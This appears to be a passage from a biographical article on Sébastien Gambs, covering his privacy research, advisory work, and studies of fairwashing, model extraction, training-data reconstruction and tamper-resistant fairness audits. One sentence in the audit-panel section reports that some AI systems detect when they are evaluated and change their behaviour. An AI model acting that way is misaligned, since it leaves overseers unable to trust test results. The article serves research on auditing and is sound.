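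Allard and colleagues called the design a "straw man", a rough first version for others to criticise. They thought existing sites could easily adopt it, but they did not build or test it. Precise access still relies on redaction, so a curious neighbour who reads the youth court ruling may recognise the family. The reading limit works only if people can't open many accounts. At 100 rulings a day, one account would need 68 years to copy CanLII's 2.5 million decisions, but a thousand accounts could do it in 25 days.

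The differential privacy part is less developed. The two text methods they cite hide an author's writing style, which could protect a judge but was not meant to protect the people the judge writes about. Their definition also assumes a table in which each row describes one person. A custody ruling describes a family, and the same person may appear in several rulings, so anyone building a working system would first have to decide whose data each ruling counts as.

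The proposal suggests that developers test their software on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. Gambs later took up the idea in medicine. LATECE's *Synthetic Data Anonymity* lists him as leader of a project, running from 2023 to 2026, with researchers at the CHUM, a Montréal university hospital. The FRQ's health branch funds the project. The team's publications include CLOVER (2026), a framework for comparing methods of generating synthetic health data by how useful and private the results are.

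### Advisory work

Gambs has also advised public bodies. LATECE's profile lists three such roles:

- He sat on the scientific committee that helped to draw up the Montréal Declaration for responsible AI, a set of ethical principles published in 2018.
- He belonged to an FRQ working group responsible for updating the ethics guidelines for research with big data and AI.
- In January 2019 he joined a Québec government working group on the responsible governance of data held by the public administration.

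The profile links only one finished document, the declaration, to these roles. It does not describe what Gambs contributed to any of them.

In 2020 he and seven co-authors wrote a report on technologies that countries had developed to limit the spread of COVID-19. Its title, as listed among Polytechnique Montréal's publications, also mentions a typology of contact-tracing apps. Such apps differ in how they affect privacy. An app that records GPS positions creates the kind of mobility trace that Gambs had used to identify people in Rennes, while one that exchanges random codes over Bluetooth can record that two phones were close together without recording where.

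### Public statements on tracking and regulation

Gambs presented his work on inference attacks to a general audience on 28 March 2024, in a lecture at UQAM called "Tous traqués" ("Everyone tracked"). According to Pieuvre, he explained that seemingly harmless data become more dangerous when combined. A watch records its owner's pulse, and electricity use can show when someone runs the washing machine or makes coffee. Together, such records can reveal a person's daily routine.

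He acknowledged that medical research could benefit from these data. As an example of the danger, he described an insurer that raises the premiums of customers whose behaviour it considers risky, without telling them why. According to the article, Canadian law does not allow this, but a later law could give insurers access to the data once they exist.

More recently, Gambs has worked on regulation through Obvia, a Québec research organisation that studies the social effects of AI. He, Vincent Gautrais and Alexandre Désy were responsible for the chapter on law and cybersecurity in Obvia's *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). Other researchers were responsible for the chapter that discusses loss of human control over AI and existential threats, so its warnings are not evidence of his views.

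The law chapter criticises how regulation changed in 2025, when governments, including Canada's in its national AI strategy, increasingly preferred voluntary rules and technical standards to binding laws. The chapter accepts that standards are indispensable. But companies often write them without outside control and charge for access, so it calls for laws alongside them and for researchers to help with the drafting. It also questions regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under relaxed rules, because there is little evidence that they work.

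Part of the chapter draws on a panel Gambs moderated about AI audits. Aïvodji and Martin, from the Privacy Commissioner project, were among the speakers. The panel compared AI audits with financial ones. An accountant auditing a listed company knows who is responsible for the accounts, which standards apply and what form the audit opinion must take. For AI, there is no agreement on who should be responsible (the developer, the organisation using the system or the state) or on what auditors should examine (the training data, the model or its effects on people).

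One suggestion was to start not with a complete audit of an AI system but with independent auditors checking whether a model behaves as its developer describes. Developers already publish technical specifications, sometimes hundreds of pages long, that describe what a model can and cannot do. The auditors would need guaranteed access to documents, data and infrastructure, which is a problem because suppliers now do most of the evaluation themselves. Standard tests may also be unreliable, because some AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour.

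The chapter proposes stricter criteria for policing and justice, where a wrongful arrest can stay on a person's record even after the police admit the mistake. Under these criteria, serious harm to privacy, equality or physical safety would count against a system however much time or money it saved. The chapter also recommends involving users, who often notice faults that auditors miss, such as biased cropping of photographs on a social network. Databases of such incidents exist, but some groups report problems more often than others, so the number of reports does not show how many people a fault has affected.

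## Research at UQAM on fairness, explanations and privacy audits

A bank that uses machine learning to decide on loans may be unwilling to show how its model works. It is then a black-box model to customers and auditors, who can see its outputs but not its inner workings. The bank can instead publish an explanation, often a much simpler model that imitates the first, such as a short list of rules. The explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models give the same answer.

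Gambs and his co-authors mostly measure unfairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions. An auditor can calculate it without knowing outcomes that outsiders rarely know, such as who would have repaid a loan. Because the gap doesn't take these outcomes into account, it can't show by itself whether a difference between groups is justified.

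Take again the bank whose model accepts 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. Two explanations each agree with it on 180 of the 200 cases, a fidelity of 90 per cent:

| | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 60 | 40 | 20 points |
| Honest explanation | 58 | 42 | 16 points |
| Misleading explanation | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The honest explanation makes the same kinds of mistakes in both groups. The misleading one also differs from the model on 20 cases, but its mistakes are all refusals in group A and all acceptances in group B. An auditor who checked only fidelity could not tell the two explanations apart. Publishing the misleading one would be fairwashing, because an auditor who measured the gap on it would conclude that the bank was fair.

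### How far fairwashing can go

Gambs studied the risk with Ulrich Aïvodji, Hiromi Arai, Olivier Fortineau, Satoshi Hara and Alain Tapp, who had sat on the jury for his master's thesis. They were concerned partly because European data protection law calls for explanations of important automated decisions but does not define a valid explanation, so a dishonest company could choose one that suits it.

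Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that such explanations exist for models trained on real data. One model predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with a gap of 13 points between men and women. They found an explanation with a fidelity of 90.8 per cent and a gap of only 5.8 points. The other model predicted which offenders in Florida would reoffend, with a gap of 17 points between racial groups. Its explanation had a gap of 8 points, but a fidelity of only 74.8 per cent. The census result is more worrying, because an auditor should be suspicious of an explanation that is wrong about a quarter of the decisions.

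Explanations of single decisions are even less reliable as evidence of fairness, because each one only has to match one answer. For each of 2,634 women whom the census model had placed in the lower income group, the researchers found an explanation that gave the same answer as the model and showed no gap among similar people.

In the 2019 results, fidelity tended to be slightly lower for people outside the group that had asked for the explanation, so an auditor might expose a misleading explanation by trying it on new people. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four data sets, four kinds of black-box model and four measures of fairness. For explanations that showed at most half of the model's real unfairness, fidelity was above 92 per cent on the census data and above 81 per cent on the Florida data, and it remained similar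 for people whom the explanation had not been designed for. Fidelity dropped sharply in a few cases, but an auditor would have missed most of the misleading explanations.

They also asked what happens when a company replaces its model but keeps the old explanation. In one census test, an explanation had a fidelity of 95 per cent for the neural network it was meant to explain, and between 93 and 95 per cent for three other models. The similar scores are not very surprising, since all four models had learned from the same data and probably agreed on most people. They still matter in practice, because companies usually train updated models on similar data. The results on another data set, Taiwanese credit card records, are weaker evidence of the danger, because the models' gaps there were only two or three points and there was little unfairness to hide.

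Aïvodji and colleagues proposed a better measure of the risk than fidelity alone. An auditor can calculate the range of gaps shown across all the explanations that reach a given fidelity. If they all show roughly the model's real gap, fairwashing is not possible at that fidelity. The range was wider for the census data than for the Florida data, which fits the earlier results.

### A test for misleading explanations

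In 2022, Gambs and Aïvodji worked on detection with the group of Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, began with a theorem about honest explanations. Let T be the share of the model's acceptances that an explanation also accepts, and F the share of its refusals that the explanation wrongly accepts. If T and F are the same in both groups, the explanation understates the model's gap by

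gap × (1 + F − T).

For the honest explanation in the table, T is 0.9 and F is 0.1, so it understates the model's 20-point gap by 20 × 0.2 = 4 points. The two gaps are equal only if the explanation is perfect or the model has no gap. A smaller gap in the explanation is therefore not evidence of dishonesty, and an auditor has to look at how the explanation's mistakes are distributed.

Their test, FRAUD-Detect, does this in three steps:

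1. People who suspect unfair treatment give the auditor their data and the decisions they received.
2. The auditor puts the same cases to the explanation and calculates, for each group, how often it wrongly accepts, wrongly refuses, rightly accepts and rightly refuses, taking the model's decision as the right answer.
3. The auditor combines the differences between the groups into a score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum of a × log(a/b) over the four rates, where a is the rate in one group and b the same rate in the other. A score above a chosen threshold indicates fairwashing.

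The honest explanation in the table scores 0. The misleading one refuses 10 of the 60 people the model accepted in group A and none of the 40 it accepted in group B. Its score is infinite because the formula divides by a rate of zero.

The auditor needs no access to the black-box model and no help from the company beyond the explanation. However, the test assumes yes-or-no decisions, two groups, and an auditor who knows which group each person belongs to. It also covers only the demographic parity gap.

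The test's biggest weakness is the choice of threshold. Shamsabadi and colleagues tried it against a company that knows about the test and tries to pass it. On the Florida data, one model had a gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could still present an explanation with no gap, while with a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 10.7 points. But explanations with only slight manipulation scored about 0.1 on average on the same data, so an auditor who sets the threshold that low risks accusing companies whose explanations are merely inaccurate. On Portuguese bank marketing data, slight and heavy manipulation received almost the same average score, about 0.035 in one comparison. The test can justify a closer investigation, but the score alone is weak proof of intent.

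Later researchers have mostly agreed with this cautious reading. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) accepts that large differences in fidelity between groups can be a sign of fairwashing, but notes that any imperfect explanation will produce some differences. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), cites a result that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case.

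*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a related trick, in which a company gives auditors a special interface and runs a different model for its customers. If the interface's answers look fair, the auditor cannot expose the deception by sending it more queries. The auditor needs a second source, such as the public website. In the paper's simulation, a model gave women favourable results at 24 per cent of the rate for men, and the company falsified enough answers to pass. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, the auditor caught the deception 70 per cent of the time, even though it had to guess people's gender from their first names. FRAUD-Detect already uses such a second source, because the complainants bring decisions the company made before any audit began.

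### When openness costs privacy

An honest explanation can still help outsiders copy the model. This is especially true of a counterfactual explanation, which tells a rejected applicant what would have changed the decision. Suppose a bank's minimum income for applicants is between $20,000 and $84,000. An outsider who sees only acceptances and refusals can halve the range with each application, and needs six applications to find the limit to within $1,000. With a counterfactual explanation, one refusal is enough, because the bank tells the applicant that an income of $43,000 would have been accepted.

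Real models use many inputs, so copying one takes more explanations, but each explanation still gives a point close to the boundary between acceptance and refusal. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020), Aïvodji, Alexandre Bolot and Gambs used such points to train copies whose outputs closely matched those of the original models, even after few queries. If its model were copied, the bank would lose a trade secret, and an attacker could study the copy without the bank noticing.

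Another way to be open is to use a model that people can read directly, so that nobody has to trust a separate explanation. Gambs and Aïvodji worked on such models with Marie-José Huguet, Mohamed Siala and Julien Ferry, a doctoral student at LAAS, Gambs's former laboratory in Toulouse. In 2021 they published FairCORELS, an open-source library that learns rule lists while limiting their unfairness. A rule list is a series of "if … then" statements, which a program tries in order until one applies.

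A readable model can reveal facts about the people in its training data, however. Gambs had studied this in Rennes with Ahmed Gmati and Michel Hurfin, in a 2012 paper on reconstructing data from a decision tree. Suppose the tree for a small medical data set has this form:

- Over 60: high risk (1 person).
- 60 or under: low risk (3 people).

The data set also records whether each person smokes. An outsider who knows only that there are four people at first has four possible descriptions of each person, or two bits of uncertainty. From the tree, the outsider learns how many are over 60, which leaves only smoking unknown, or one bit per person. A larger tree that also split on smoking would remove the remaining uncertainty. The reconstructed rows would still not include names, but an outsider could try to match them with other records.

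Ferry, Aïvodji, Gambs, Huguet and Siala extended this method to other readable models, including rule lists, in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2024). They measured the leak by how much uncertainty about the training data remained. At the same accuracy, models from an exact search for the best rules were often shorter, and so more readable, while revealing less than models built one step at a time.

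Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, reveal far more because each tree divides the same people differently and an attacker can combine the counts from all of them. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (2024), a related study by Ferry and other colleagues, showed that the structure of a forest can be enough to recover most of its training data.

The same five researchers surveyed these conflicts in *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023), which the journal *Computational Intelligence* published in 2025. The triangle consists of fairness, interpretability (how well people can understand a model) and privacy. Fairwashing concerns the relationship between fairness and interpretability, and data reconstruction concerns the relationship between interpretability and privacy.

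Fairness and privacy can conflict as well. The noise that differential privacy adds distorts statistics about small groups the most. An error of three people is 0.3 per cent of a group of 1,000 but 15 per cent of a group of 20. Publishing a fairness guarantee can also help an attacker. Suppose a company announces that its model's gap is below 2 points, and an attacker has guessed the sex of everyone in the training data. If those guesses imply a gap of 10 points, some of them must be wrong, and the attacker can change the least certain ones until the gap falls below 2 points. Ferry and the same colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2023.

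The survey also describes cases in which the aims support each other. It concludes that careful design can often reconcile them, although this is hard to do without making the model less accurate.

### Testing how much a model reveals

A privacy audit can test a company's claim that its model protects privacy. The auditor attacks the model and uses the attack's success to measure how much the model reveals about the people in its data. Suppose an attack correctly identifies 60 per cent of the people in the training data as members and wrongly identifies 10 per cent of the people outside it as members. Differential privacy limits the ratio between these two rates to e^ε, so ε must be at least ln 6, or about 1.8. If the company promised ε = 1, the audit has shown that the model does not meet that limit. A failed attack proves much less, as the tests of BLIP had shown. PANORAMIA (2024), which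 Gambs developed with Mathias Lécuyer and others, audits a model in this way without retraining it.

Gambs and Ferry also tested whether differential privacy prevents the reconstruction of training data. In a differentially private forest, the designer adds random noise to the counts in each tree. The attack in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) searches for the data set most likely to have produced the noisy forest. The experiments varied the privacy parameter ε and the number of trees, and compared the attack's errors with the forest's accuracy on data that included the Florida records.

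Noise made the reconstruction less accurate, but forests with meaningful privacy guarantees still revealed part of their data. The only forests that fully resisted reconstruction predicted no better than a program that always gives the same answer. This is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which does not rule out an attacker learning something. The attacker in these experiments had the whole forest and knew how the designer had added the noise. Someone who could only send queries to the model would find reconstruction harder.

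### Fairness audits that protect both sides

Fairness audits rely on sensitive data about people's group membership. *P2NIA* (2025), a scheme by Gambs, Jade Garcia Bourrée and others, avoids sending real records between a company and its auditor. The auditor tells the company which protected group to examine and how many cases to supply. The company runs its model on some of its internal data, uses the results to produce artificial records with differential privacy, and sends these to the auditor, who calculates the gap between groups. The auditor needs no data set of its own, and the company does not have to hand over its model.

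The scheme works only if the company is honest. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that nothing in P2NIA proves that the decisions in the artificial records came from the real model. A company could change them before sending the file. This is a serious objection if the audit is meant to catch wrongdoing, but less serious if a company wants help finding its own mistakes.

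In 2023, Gambs, Shamsabadi, Papernot and others published a cryptographic method that lets a company prove it trained a decision tree fairly without revealing the tree or the data. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which Gambs had already considered for his identity card design. Such methods give strong guarantees, but they usually require the company to take part in the protocol and can need a lot of computation.

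Gambs's most substantial paper of 2026, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026), tries a lighter method. Gambs wrote it with Godinot, Ferry and Sofiane Azogagh, and he lists the last two among his doctoral students. The paper assumes that the company will cheat if it can. As a real example, it cites a 2025 Reuters report about Japanese regulators who were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. According to the report, Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements it found.

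A company that knows the auditor's questions can pass by falsifying very few answers. If the real gap between the groups is d, the permitted gap is t and the smaller group in the audit has n people, the company must change at least (d − t) × n answers. For example, if the auditor asks about 200 people from each group and allows a gap of 10 points, a company with a gap of 11 points can pass by changing two answers. The auditor may include canaries, which are cases whose true answer is already known, but if 20 of the 400 cases are canaries, the chance of catching at least one of the two changes is about 10 per cent.

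The proposed protocol, R²esPIR, hides the auditor's choice of cases:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a list of candidates much longer than the audit needs.
2. The company records its model's decision for every candidate and sends the auditor a digest, a short summary that commits it to those answers.
3. The auditor retrieves only the answers it wants, using private information retrieval. For each one, it sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the chosen position and 0 everywhere else. The company multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, all without decrypting anything.
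4. The auditor decrypts the total, which is the chosen answer. The company never learns which one it was.

Suppose the list in the example has 4,000 candidates, half from each group, and the auditor secretly picks 400 at random. The gap among those 400 can easily differ by 5 points or more from the gap in the whole list. To be about 95 per cent sure of passing, the company would have to reduce the gap in the whole list to roughly 2 points, which means changing 180 answers instead of two. The share of answers changed would rise from 0.5 to 4.5 per cent, and the chance that at least one of 20 canaries exposes the company would rise from about 10 to 60 per cent.

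The company does not have to change its model, and the extra computation is modest. But the regulator must have the power to impose the protocol, and the company must not be able to recognise the canaries. Even with secrecy, a company could answer the whole list with a fairer model than the one it uses for its customers. The auditor can detect this only through the canaries, and so still needs some answers from a source the company does not control, as Bourrée and colleagues had argued.
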